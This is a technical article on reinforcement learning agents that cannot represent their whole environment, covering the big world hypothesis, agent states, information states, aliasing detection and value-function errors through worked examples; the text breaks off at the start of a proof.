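# Reinforcement learning agents that cannot represent their whole environment

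## The agent, its environment and the claim that the world is bigger

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The learning system is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. For a cleaning robot, the action is a motor command, the observation is a camera picture, and the reward might be one point for each gram of dust. Much of the classical theory assumes that the agent can in principle learn the best action for every situation the environment can produce. But a physical agent has finite memory and computing speed, and its environment can produce far more situations than it could store. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme by Richard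 Sutton, one of the founders of the field, and colleagues, therefore aims at long-lived agents in a "vastly more complex world". How well such an agent can do, and whether it should ever stop learning, depends on its exact limitations.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. Suppose the cleaning robot's state is just its battery level, high or low, which it can read from a gauge. Cleaning with a high battery earns 2 points and leaves the battery high half the time and low the other half. Docking with a low battery earns nothing and always restores the charge.

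A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: here, "clean on high, dock on low". The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a state under a policy. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

v(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The Bellman equation turns this endless sum into a relation between a state and its successors:

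v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ].

For the robot, with γ = 0.9, it yields v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (½ v(high) + ½ v(low)) and v(low) = 0.9 × v(high). The solution is about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. To find the best policy, the agent needs the value of each action as well. The optimal action value q*(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, so that

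q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max q*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. An optimal policy picks the action with the largest q* in every state.

Without the gauge, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment still has a state, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. The robot should clean at one charge and dock at the other, but its camera shows the same picture at both. It can do better by counting how many steps it has cleaned since it last docked. This count summarizes the robot's history h, everything it has done and observed so far. A summary is a Markov state if it predicts future observations and rewards as well as the whole history does.

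The agent retains only its agent state x. A rule φ maps histories to agent states, x = φ(h), and in practice the agent computes each new x from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. Suppose the robot's counter stops at two, a low battery stays low until the robot docks, and the robot has no other information about its charge. After two cleaning steps the battery is still high with probability 1/4, and after five with probability 1/32, yet both histories produce the same x. Researchers call it aliasing when histories that require different predictions or actions share an agent state.

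The agent also needs a way to store its values. A table with one entry per state works for two battery levels. But there are 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible pictures of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, a number about 17,000 digits long, and no table could hold an entry for each. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that estimates the values of all states using one set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula may not be able to match every true value. Suppose rooms 1, 2 and 3 have true values 0, 6 and 0, and the robot estimates them with a straight line, which has one weight for its height and one for its slope. If the robot visits the rooms equally often and minimises its squared error, the best line is flat at 2 and misses the true values by 2, 4 and 2. More visits in the same proportions would not reduce these errors, because the line is already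 the best fit.

### What the hypothesis claims

Khurram Javed and Sutton, then his doctoral supervisor, published the big world hypothesis in 2024 in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. It holds that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore does not perceive the whole state of the world, and even if it did, it could not represent the right value or action for every state. Javed had made the point about representation more strongly in a March 2023 talk. According to a summary by Amii, an Alberta research institute, no amount of data would enable such an agent to represent the best policy or its exact values. The robot's straight line is a small example of this, because it has too few weights even though its data are complete.

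Limited perception and limited representation can occur separately. In Go, both players see the entire position, but the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and no known agent stores the correct value of each. Kuhn poker, a betting game with a deck of three cards, hides the opponent's card, yet its complete solution fits on a page. Better sensors or a better memory for past observations help when the agent cannot see enough, while more weights help when it cannot represent enough. A better sensor can make the representation problem harder, because the agent can then tell more situations apart. Sutton expects both limits to persist in any artificial general intelligence. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* presents his view that such a system will only ever approximate the world around it and the best action to take.

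The hypothesis covers "many" problems, but it fails for some. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 reachable positions, and a cheap microcontroller can store the best move for each. The hypothesis is also informal, because "orders of magnitude larger" doesn't specify a unit. Counting states makes nearly every environment look enormous, including those where the same action is best in most states. Theorists must define an agent's capacity before they can prove anything, and they choose different measures. A precursor of the hypothesis is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that people with limited knowledge and computing ability look for choices that are good enough because they cannot find the best one.

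In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that because the agent's approximations will be severe, it should keep learning and fit them to the part of the world it is currently in. Researchers call this continual adjustment "tracking". In the three-room example, a robot that stays in any two of the rooms for a while can use a straight line that fits both exactly.

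### Growing computing power

The obvious objection is that computers improve. Sutton uses the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows by two orders of magnitude in ten years. At that rate, a fixed gap of six orders of magnitude would close in thirty years. Anyone who holds that the world will stay bigger must therefore explain why the gap either grows with the agent or is too large for this growth in computing power to matter.

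Sutton's main reason is that the world contains other agents. Javed adds in the same interview that two of the largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. If everybody's hardware improves, the agent's surroundings become more complex along with the agent. This argument is sound for exact modelling, because an agent with n bits of memory would need all of them to store a copy of a rival's n bits, leaving none for working out a reply. But acting well does not always require an exact model. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent, however powerful, without modelling anybody. A driver at a junction mostly needs to know whether the other cars will stop. The argument is strongest where the outcome depends on the details of another mind, as in Sutton's example of talking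 to investors and caring what was going on in their heads. The same is true of negotiation, trading on financial markets and any contest in which each side learns to exploit the other's habits.

Another argument, from *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), is that an environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent inside it. Better hardware cannot change this, because the hardware is also part of the environment. But the argument only establishes that the environment is larger, possibly by a single bit, whereas the hypothesis is that it is larger by orders of magnitude. The extra capacity may also consist of things that never affect the agent's reward, as the far side of the moon never affects a cleaning robot's.

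Better computers also tend to come with better sensors, so an agent that keeps one table entry per picture falls further behind with every generation of hardware. Doubling the number of pixels squares the number of possible pictures, while doubling the memory only doubles the number of entries the agent can keep. Function approximation exists because agents don't need a separate entry for each picture, and most of the new pictures show the same rooms in finer detail. The growth in possible pictures is therefore little evidence that a network that has learned to ignore the extra detail also falls behind.

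The last argument concerns the detail of the physical world. Javed said there are infinitely many things to learn, and Sutton said any simulation of the world is "microscopic" beside it, mentioning the friction and wear in a robot's motors. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that a new generation of self-driving car companies had trained their systems primarily in simulation and then adapted them to real roads, with good results. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build the simulator. He assumed the engineers had several times trained the cars, found an unacceptable gap between simulation and road, and repaired the simulator. He would rather have the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car drives.

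If Huang's description is right, a simulator vastly smaller than the world was enough to train a useful driver, so the world's detail does not rule out a compact solution. If Javed's description is also right, that solution stayed adequate only because people kept revising it, and his complaint is about who does the revising. His word "infinitely" is stronger than the hypothesis needs, since a finite world would be enough if the agent's inability to represent all of it reduces its reward. The arguments from rival agents and from containment make a strong case that an agent cannot have a perfect model of its world, but they do not establish how much reward an agent with an imperfect model must lose.

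### The case for simple solutions

Javed and Sutton contrast their hypothesis with the view that many real problems have simple solutions, which an overparameterized agent can represent. Such an agent has more adjustable weights than a good solution needs. Once it finds one, it can stop learning and act well forever. In the three-room example, one more weight is enough. With a term for the square of the room number, the curve passes through 0, 6 and 0 exactly, so the robot never has to adjust it again.

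This view has considerable merit, because a good policy can be much smaller than the environment it acts in. A living room holds more than 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a thermostat heats it reasonably well by comparing the measured temperature with a set one. To keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a controller can use a linear rule with four weights, one each for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Physical regularities like these recur across tasks, so a large network benefits from learning them.

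An agent with fixed weights can also adapt. A language model responds differently after its user supplies new information, even though its weights don't change. Javed concedes this point to Sequoia Capital, explaining that added context changes the model's state, which the model has learned during training to use in its next prediction. In the terms above, the agent state x changes while the rule that turns x into action stays the same. One fixed solution could therefore let an overparameterized agent adjust to many different circumstances.

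Javed answers with a case from medicine. Some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains revise a skill that depended on something that had been true for twenty years. A defender of fixed solutions can reply that sufficiently broad training would have included walking by sight from the start. Training could indeed include any contingency the designers can name. The disagreement therefore depends on how many contingencies matter, how much reward an agent loses on those its training left out, and whether enlarging the agent or letting it keep learning takes fewer resources. These are empirical questions, and the answers can differ from one problem to the next. Experiments with larger agents provide direct evidence on them.

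The answers also affect the choice of algorithm. According to Amii, Javed argued in his 2023 talk that methods which work well for overparameterized agents can fail when the world is big, and he recommended algorithms that learn continually and need little computation. Efficiency matters because a small agent can do only a limited number of calculations. If each update takes half as long, the same hardware can update a network about twice as large in the time available.

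Some companies already occupy a middle position. Javed cites Cursor, which makes programming software. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and then updates the weights of its autocomplete model in one batch. He counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient form, because a single user cannot teach their own copy of the model something specific.

He and Sutton are now building a company on the stronger version. In July 2026 they left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI firm, to found Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes as a small laboratory for real-time learning from experience. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his* reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power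 of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts alone. He said that with the right algorithms it could become possible in five to ten years.

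## Whether a limited agent can have a true state

The cleaning robot whose counter stops at two cannot tell two cleaning steps from five, so its agent state is not Markov. More memory can sometimes fix this, depending on what "state" means. Researchers use the word for four different things.

### Four meanings of "state"

The environment's own state s is whatever, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. For the robot, this is the battery's charge. The state exists whether or not the agent can observe it.

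The history h is always Markov, because it leaves nothing out, but it keeps growing. A robot that stored ten 84-by-84-pixel greyscale pictures every second would need about 6 gigabytes a day.

An agent can predict as well from a sufficient summary, such as a Markov state, as from the full history, and the summary may be far smaller. For example, the robot can forget everything that happened before it last docked, since docking always restores the charge.

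The agent state x is what the agent actually retains, and its update rule has the form

x′ = f(x, a, o),

where a is the latest action and o the observation that followed it. Applying f at every step from the beginning gives the map φ from histories to agent states. The designer is free to choose f, whereas the environment determines which summaries are sufficient. An agent has a true state if its x is a sufficient summary.

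### Summaries that lose nothing

The classic sufficient summary is the belief state, the probability of each environment state given the history. If the robot starts with a full battery and cleans n times, the probability it assigns to a high battery is (1/2)ⁿ. Bayes' rule turns the old belief, the action and the observation into the new belief, so the belief state has the form of an agent state. But the calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have, as Sinha and Mahajan point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024).

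Size is another obstacle, because a belief over N environment states consists of N − 1 separate numbers. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the game Battleship with about 2¹⁰⁰ states, not counting the possible ship positions. Even an agent that held the right belief would still have to work out what to do with it. Abel and Herrmann's lecture *Beyond the Markov Property* (2025) cites a proof that planning in partially observable problems without a time limit is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case.

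In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a summary made of predictions instead of hidden states. The predictions are about "tests", such as whether the robot would see a wall if it moved forward twice. A few core tests can be enough, because in many systems every other prediction is a weighted sum of theirs. The number a system needs depends on a table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the probability of that test succeeding after that history in each cell. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that k core tests suffice exactly when the table has at most k linearly independent columns. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), some systems have a short list of core tests even though no model with finitely many hidden states describes them.

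However, even a short list of numbers may not fit in a finite memory. The robot's belief is a single number, but it can take the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. An agent with k bits of memory can distinguish only 2ᵏ of them.

Both summaries are special cases, or close relatives, of the information state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define it by two conditions. For every history h, with x = φ(h), and every action a:

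1. x predicts the expected reward as well as h does: E[r | h, a] = E[r | x, a].
2. x predicts its own next value as well as h does: P(x′ | h, a) = P(x′ | x, a).

A constant x would satisfy the condition on x′ but usually fail the one on rewards. Neither condition requires x to predict observations. If a television in the living room shows random pictures that never affect the reward, the robot can ignore it and still have an information state. Information states can therefore be smaller than Markov states, which have to predict the pictures' probabilities too. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the best policy using an information state gets as much reward as the best policy using the whole history.

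### When a finite memory is enough

The memory an exact Markov state needs depends on how many groups of histories it must distinguish. Two histories belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future observations and rewards, whatever the agent does next. A Markov state must differ between groups, but it can be the same for all histories within a group. Two histories in the same group will still share a group after the same action and observation, so the agent can update its group step by step. If there are N groups, log₂ N bits, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient. If there are infinitely many, no finite agent state is Markov.

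The robot has infinitely many groups, because each further cleaning step halves its expected reward for cleaning. Subramanian and colleagues describe a similar case, a machine that wears out unseen between inspections. Its condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an exact information state, but that time can grow without limit. By contrast, if the agent observes the environment's full state δ steps late, it only needs to remember the latest state it has seen and the actions taken since. With finitely many states and actions, these fit in a finite memory.

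The choice of f matters as well as the number of bits. Many agents keep only the last few observations. In the T-maze, a standard test problem, the first square is blue or red, and its colour indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. If the agent's window of observations is shorter than the corridor, it no longer has the colour when it must turn, even though one bit would have been enough to store it.

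An agent can also act perfectly well without an exact state. Suppose the robot earns nothing for cleaning with a low battery or for docking, and docking always leaves the battery high. With γ = 0.9, its best results from a full battery are:

| What the robot has | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge | Clean on high, dock on low | 13.8 |
| Counter that stops at two | Clean twice, then dock | 10.7 |
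| No memory, but a random choice | Clean with probability 0.65 at each step | 7.6 |
| No memory and no randomness | Always clean | 3.6 |

With an unlimited counter, the robot would still achieve only 10.7, because the best policy never cleans three times in a row. The short counter is not Markov, but the robot loses no reward by using it. The robot achieves 10.7 rather than 13.8 because it cannot see its charge, and no amount of memory can close that gap.

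The two bottom rows illustrate a general result that Sinha and Mahajan review. If x is an information state, some fixed rule from x to actions is as good as any policy. Otherwise, random choices or a rule that changes with time can help. In one of their examples, the agent walks along numbered cells and sees only each cell's colour. The correct action earns a point and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one loses a point and sends it back to the start. The agent cannot always work out the correct action from the colours, but it can with a clock, because an agent that never errs is always in the cell its clock indicates. At γ = 0.9, a policy that uses the clock earns 10 points, against about 4 for the best fixed rule from colours to actions. But the clock has to count for ever, which an agent with finite memory cannot do.

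### Whether learned weights count as state

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) divides the agent state into three parts. The aleatoric state summarizes the agent's current situation, the epistemic state holds what it has learned about the environment, and the algorithmic state holds data for its own computations. The name "aleatoric" also appears in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021), and Lu and colleagues also use "situational". Their main example is a simplified version of DQN, a neural-network agent that learned to play arcade games from screen images. Its aleatoric state is the last few screens, and its epistemic state is the network's weights and a buffer of stored experience. A variant trains several networks and follows one for a while before drawing another at random. It stores the current network's number as algorithmic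 state.

If x includes only the screens, DQN can respond differently to the same x on Monday and Tuesday because it has trained in between. Including the weights in x makes the agent one unchanging rule f, and learning becomes one way of updating x. Anyone who says an agent has "stopped learning" therefore has to specify which part has stopped changing. A memory limit has to cover all three parts, since an agent can store facts about its past in its weights as easily as in a counter.

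Whether a finite state can be exact also depends on whether knowledge counts as state. Lu and colleagues use an environment of coins with unknown biases. An agent that knew a coin landed heads 60% of the time would need no memory to predict the next toss. If every bias seems equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss, after m heads in t tosses, is (m + 1)/(t + 2). This is 0.58 after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 0.60 after 600 in 1,000. An exact state must then keep both counts, which grow without limit. In richer environments the history can contain far more information than a bounded agent can store, which they call the "curse of knowledge", so the agent must choose what to retain.

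A crude aleatoric state can be adequate. Dong and colleagues simulated a service station where an agent chooses between fast and slow service. The agent's aleatoric state is a single bit that records whether a customer is present. This state is not Markov, because new arrivals depend on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. But the best policy is to use fast service at every step, so the agent doesn't need to remember those customers. The agent learned from experience that faster service brought more business, while two simpler agents stayed with slow service.

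### The cost of forgetting

Forgetting doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the service station, but in the following task every forgotten bit lowers the reward it can expect. At each step, the agent guesses 0 or 1 and earns a point if its guess matches the bit that arrived n steps earlier. Then a new bit arrives, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last n bits determine which guesses will earn the next n points. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of these bits, so an exact state needs n bits to distinguish them.

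Suppose the agent has only k bits. The limit on its accuracy derived here is a fresh calculation and not a published result, although it uses the standard tools of information theory that Lu and colleagues set out. The main one is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a guess that is right with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when the agent guesses blindly and 0 when it is certain to be right. The argument runs as follows:

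1. Pick any moment and call the last n bits b₁, …, bₙ, in the order in which the agent will have to repeat them. Its entire memory x, weights included, has k bits, so it contains at most k bits of information about them.
2. Divide this information into shares. The share of bᵢ is what x adds about bᵢ for someone who already knows b₁ to bᵢ₋₁. By the chain rule of information theory, the shares add up to at most k.
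3. By the time bᵢ is due, the agent may have learned the earlier bits from its rewards, which the shares allow for. The bits that have arrived since are independent of bᵢ and do not help. The guess therefore contains no more information about bᵢ than its share.
4. A guess that is right with probability pᵢ leaves at most H(pᵢ) bits of uncertainty about bᵢ, so it contains at least 1 − H(pᵢ) bits of information. Adding up over all n guesses gives Σ(1 − H(pᵢ)) ≤ k.
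5. Because H is concave, the entropy of the average accuracy p is at least the average of the entropies. Dividing by n gives

1 − H(p) ≤ k/n.

For n = 100 and k = 50, H(p) must be at least 1/2, so p is at most about 0.89. The simplest method is to store every second bit and guess the others, which is right about 75% of the time. A better one stores 25 of every 100 bits exactly and divides the other 75 into groups of three, keeping only the majority value of each group. A bit agrees with the majority of its group three times in four, so the overall accuracy is about 0.81. (Both methods need a few extra bits to keep track of their place.)

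With 99 bits of memory the limit is above 0.999, so an agent that just misses an exact state may perform almost as well as one that has it. With one bit the limit is 0.56, hardly better than chance. The big world hypothesis concerns gaps at least this large, and the gap clearly hurts performance here. But the task is extreme because its bits have no pattern and are all equally important. If they repeated every five steps, five bits of memory would be enough for any n.

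### States that are nearly sufficient

Subramanian and colleagues allow for small losses by relaxing both conditions for an information state. The agent has a reward estimate r̂ and an estimate P̂ of how x changes. Together with the map φ, these form an approximate information state with errors ε and δ if, for every history h and action a:

1. The reward estimate is off by at most ε: |E[r | h, a] − r̂(x, a)| ≤ ε.
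2. The predicted distribution of x′ is off by at most δ: d(P(x′ | h, a), P̂(x′ | x, a)) ≤ δ.

Here d is a distance between probability distributions, such as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. When both errors are zero, the definition reduces to the exact one.

The robot's counter qualifies with small errors. When it reads two, the true expected reward for cleaning is between 0 and 0.5, depending on how many times the robot has cleaned, so an estimate of 0.25 is off by at most ε = 0.25. The counter's next reading depends only on its present reading and the action, so δ = 0. If the counter stops at m instead of at two, ε = 2⁻ᵐ. An exact state would need an unlimited counter, but a counter that stops at ten fits in four bits and has an error below 0.001.

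The definition is strict because it covers every history. An agent in the delayed-bit task that forgets one bit in every hundred is still right 99.5% of the time. But when a forgotten bit is due, the true expected reward for guessing 1 is either 0 or 1, and the best estimate is 1/2, so ε = 1/2 at that step. The two errors limit how much reward an agent can lose by planning with x. The agent can learn φ, r̂ and P̂ from data by reducing these errors, without first knowing how the environment works.

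### How an agent can detect aliasing

An agent cannot measure ε and δ directly without the history it has discarded. Allen and colleagues propose an indirect test that compares two value estimates the agent can compute from x alone.

The Monte Carlo method averages the total reward that follows each visit to x. One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), adds the next reward to the current value estimate of the next agent state, as in the Bellman equation. It therefore assumes that the future depends only on that next agent state. A parameter λ blends the two methods, from TD(0) at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo at λ = 1. If x is Markov, every λ leads to the same values. Under aliasing, the values can differ, and the lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values for two settings of λ.

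In the T-maze, suppose the correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and there is no discounting. A blue starting square means the reward is up, a red one means it is down, and the two are equally likely. The agent sees only the colour of its current square, and at the junction it turns up with probability 2/3. Monte Carlo gives the blue start a value of 2/3 and the red start 1/3. TD(0) gives both 1/2, because it estimates their values from the value of the junction, which looks the same on blue and red runs. The difference of 1/6 at each start shows that the agent has forgotten something that affects its expected reward. If the agent remembers the colour, the two methods agree.

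If the agent went up exactly half the time, both methods would give 1/2 everywhere and the problem would not show. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, almost all policies do, so a small random change to the policy will nearly always reveal the problem.

The test can still miss aliasing. In their Parity Check problem, the agent sees two colours in succession and must then go up if they match and down if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero and every policy has zero discrepancy, even though memory would help. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always revealed the aliasing.

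The discrepancy can also guide what an agent remembers. Allen and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, and penalised them for disagreement between two value estimates with different λ. Across 30 runs on Battleship, a partially observable Pac-Man and two versions of a rock-sampling task, these agents learned faster and finished with more reward than those trained without the penalty. On the larger rock-sampling task, agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a safe 10 points and never improved. On small classic problems, both kinds of agent were close to optimal.

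These results show that the penalty helps in practice, but a nonzero penalty is hard to interpret in a small agent. The theorems apply to value estimates that have converged, and estimates that are still changing can disagree because they are inaccurate. If the network has too few weights, TD(0) and Monte Carlo can also settle on different approximations, even when the agent sees the environment's full state. An agent that correctly detects aliasing may have too little memory to fix it. In the delayed-bit task with n = 100, the last 100 bits are a true state and a simple function of the history, but an agent with 50 bits of memory cannot hold them.

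## Whether a limited agent can have a true value function

Most reinforcement learning agents choose actions by estimating values, usually with the Bellman equation, which assumes a Markov state. A limited agent often lacks such a state, so whether it can have a true value function depends on what it assigns values to. Every history has an exact value, even if the agent cannot store that history. An agent state also has a value under a given policy, which is the average value of the histories that lead to it, but an optimal value for each agent state may not exist.

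### Values of histories

Let q*(h, a) be the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect after history h and action a, and let v*(h) be the largest after h alone. If rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations, Dong and colleagues show that these values satisfy

v*(h) = max q*(h, a), with the maximum over actions a,

q*(h, a) = E[ r + γ v*(h′) ],

where h′ is h with the action and the next observation added. No other bounded functions satisfy both equations. The result holds however complicated the environment is, because the history can serve as the state of an enormous Markov decision process.

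The values are unique because of the discount factor. Let D be the smallest upper bound on the difference between two bounded solutions across all histories. Taking maxima and expectations cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the right-hand sides of the equations differ by at most γD. The left-hand sides equal the right-hand sides, so D is at most γD, which is possible only if D is zero. Uniqueness can fail if unbounded solutions are allowed. In an environment that never gives any reward, every true value is 0, yet a function that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step also satisfies the equations.

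These values are of little direct use to an agent. Even with two actions and two observations, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps. An agent that has a single stream of experience never sees the same history twice, so it gets only one sample of the rewards that follow each history. To learn anything, it has to pool histories, and its agent state determines which ones are pooled together.

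### Values of agent states

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what pooling does to values. They studied agents that act on their latest observation alone, which is then the agent state x. The environment's hidden state s still has an ordinary value v(s) under a policy π, because hiding a state does not change the rewards that follow it. They define the value of x as the average

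v(x) = Σ P(s | x) v(s),

where P(s | x) is the share of the time the environment spends in s when the agent is in x. For these shares to exist, the environment must be ergodic, which means that the starting point has no effect on them in the long run.

The shares depend on the policy. If the cleaning robot with no memory cleans half the time and docks otherwise, its battery is high two thirds of the time, and cleaning earns 1.33 points on average. If it cleans nine times in ten, its battery is high only 18% of the time, and cleaning earns 0.36. The camera picture and the action are the same in both cases, but the expected immediate reward is almost three quarters lower in the second because the robot follows a different policy. With a Markov state, the expected immediate reward for an action would not depend on how the agent usually behaves.

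The averages can also violate the Bellman equation. In the T-maze where the agent turns up with probability 2/3, the blue start is worth 2/3 and the junction is worth 1/2 on average. No reward or discount comes between them, so the Bellman equation requires the two values to be equal.

TD(0) still settles on definite numbers. Singh and colleagues prove that it converges to the solution of

V(x) = Σ P(s | x) E[ r + γ V(x′) | s ].

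This equation would be correct for a different environment, one that redraws the hidden state from P(s | x) every time the agent enters x. In that environment, the colour of the starting square would not affect which turn is correct, which is why TD(0) values both starts equally.

### Two states that look alike

Singh and colleagues' main example has two hidden states, which produce the same observation. The agent has two buttons, called red and green here. Red is correct in state 1 and green in state 2. The correct button earns 1 point and switches the state, while the wrong one loses 1 point and leaves the state unchanged.

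An agent that always presses red succeeds at most once, because it ends up stuck in state 2, where red is wrong. An agent that flips a coin is right half the time. An agent with one bit of memory can store its last press and alternate, making at most one mistake.

| What the agent does | Long-run reward per step |
|---|---|
| Presses the same button every time | −1 |
| Flips a coin | 0 |
| Remembers its last press and alternates | +1 |

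Singh and colleagues conclude that merging just two states can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, since the rewards can be scaled up at will. More strikingly, the loss covers the full range of possible results even without scaling. With rewards between −1 and +1, the best deterministic policy without memory gets the worst possible long-run result, whereas one more bit of information would allow the best.

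The example also shows how an agent can go wrong by trusting learned values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating q*, moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next agent state. Suppose the agent explores by pressing red nine times in ten. The environment is then in state 2 for 90% of the time, so green earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and red earns −0.8. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to 8 for green and 6.4 for red. But if the agent then presses green at every step, it succeeds at most once and loses a point at every other step, so its discounted total is −8 at best. If it had explored mostly with green, the estimate for red would have been higher. Singh and colleagues prove that when states are hidden, the values Q-learning converges to depend on the policy the agent follows while learning.

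In an ordinary Markov decision process, q* is well defined because one policy is best from every state. An agent can improve its choice in one state without lowering the value of any other. Aliasing removes this guarantee. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, two starts lead to places that look the same to the agent. An action that earns 100 after one start loses 100 after the other, and a second action does the reverse. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, its expected payoff at that step is 200p − 100 after one start and 100 − 200p after the other. No p maximises both, so no single policy achieves the optimal value from both starts, and choosing a best policy requires deciding how much weight to give each start.

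### Errors an agent can and cannot measure

At least for a fixed policy, an agent can look for the best approximation to the true values. The natural measure is the value error, the average squared difference between the true value v(s) and the agent's estimate v̂(x), weighted by how often each state occurs. But an agent cannot calculate this error from its experience, even with unlimited data.

Two processes in which the agent makes no choices can produce the same random stream of rewards but have different state values. The first has a single state and gives a reward of 0 or 2 at each step, depending on a coin flip. The second has two states that look alike to the agent. One always gives a reward of 0, the other always gives 2, and after each step a coin flip decides whether the process stays or switches. With γ = 0, a state's value is its expected next reward, which is 1 in the first process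 and either 0 or 2 in the second. An estimate of 1 therefore has a value error of 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, but the agent cannot tell from the data whether its error is 0 or 1.

It can still find the best estimate, because it can measure a related quantity. Let G be the discounted reward that actually follows a visit to a state. The return error is the average of (G − v̂(x))², and an agent can compute it from data. Writing G − v̂ as (G − v) + (v − v̂) and squaring gives

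return error = value error + average of (G − v(s))².

The cross term is zero because G equals v(s) on average in every state. The last term measures the randomness of the rewards and does not depend on the estimate, so any estimate that minimises the return error also minimises the value error. In the example, an estimate of 1 has a return error of 1 in both processes, but the error comes entirely from the coin in one and entirely from the hidden state in the other.

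The Bellman error is the average over states of the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, E[ r + γ v̂(x′) ] − v̂(x). It is zero when all the values are exact. But two processes that produce identical data can require different estimates to minimise it, so an agent cannot always determine the minimising estimates from the data alone.

Suppose the agent alternates between "home" and trips away from it. Leaving home earns 0. Each step away earns −1, except the last, which earns 1 and brings the agent home. Each step away has probability 1/2 of being the last. In one version, there is a single "away" state, and a coin flip at each step decides whether the trip ends. In the other, the coin flip happens one step earlier, so there are two "away" states, one for the last step and one for all the others. The agent cannot tell these two states apart, and it sees exactly the same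 sequences in both versions.

In the version with one "away" state, estimates of 0 for home and away have no Bellman error, because the expected reward is 0 everywhere. In the other version, the reward is certain to be +1 in one "away" state and −1 in the other. For γ close to 1, let d be the estimate for home minus the estimate for away. The three gaps are then about −d at home, 1 + d on the last step and −1 on the others. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the Bellman error is

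(d² + (1 + d)² + 1) / 3.

This is 2/3 at d = 0 and falls to its minimum of 1/2 at d = −1/2. To minimise the error, the agent would have to rate home half a point lower than away in one version and the same as away in the other, but it cannot tell from its experience which version it is in.

An error that the agent can measure may still be a bad target. One example is the average squared temporal-difference error, which compares v̂(x) with the single reward and next state that followed. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent from a start state to one of two visible rooms, which give rewards of 1 and 0. The true values are 1/2 for the start, and 1 and 0 for the rooms. Their average squared error is 1/8, because the first step always has an error of size 1/2 and the second has none. If the agent instead values the rooms at 3/4 and 1/4, every error has size 1/4 and the average squared error falls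 to 1/16. Minimising this error would therefore move the agent's estimates away from the true values, even though the agent can see every state.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) examines why methods that directly minimise the Bellman error perform poorly and why a lower error need not mean better performance. It attributes much of the problem to finite data, particularly data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. When some states are hidden from an agent, it has good reason to fit the returns it observes. If it uses TD(0) instead for speed, it may settle on different values.

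### Why discounting does not change the ranking

Accurate value estimates do not determine which policy is best when different policies have higher values in different states. One solution is to average each policy's values across states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Singh and colleagues prove that in a continuing problem, this weighted average is equivalent to the policy's average reward.

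Let μ(s) be the long-run share of time a policy spends in state s, r̄ its average reward per step, and J = Σ μ(s) v(s) its average discounted value. The proof has three steps:

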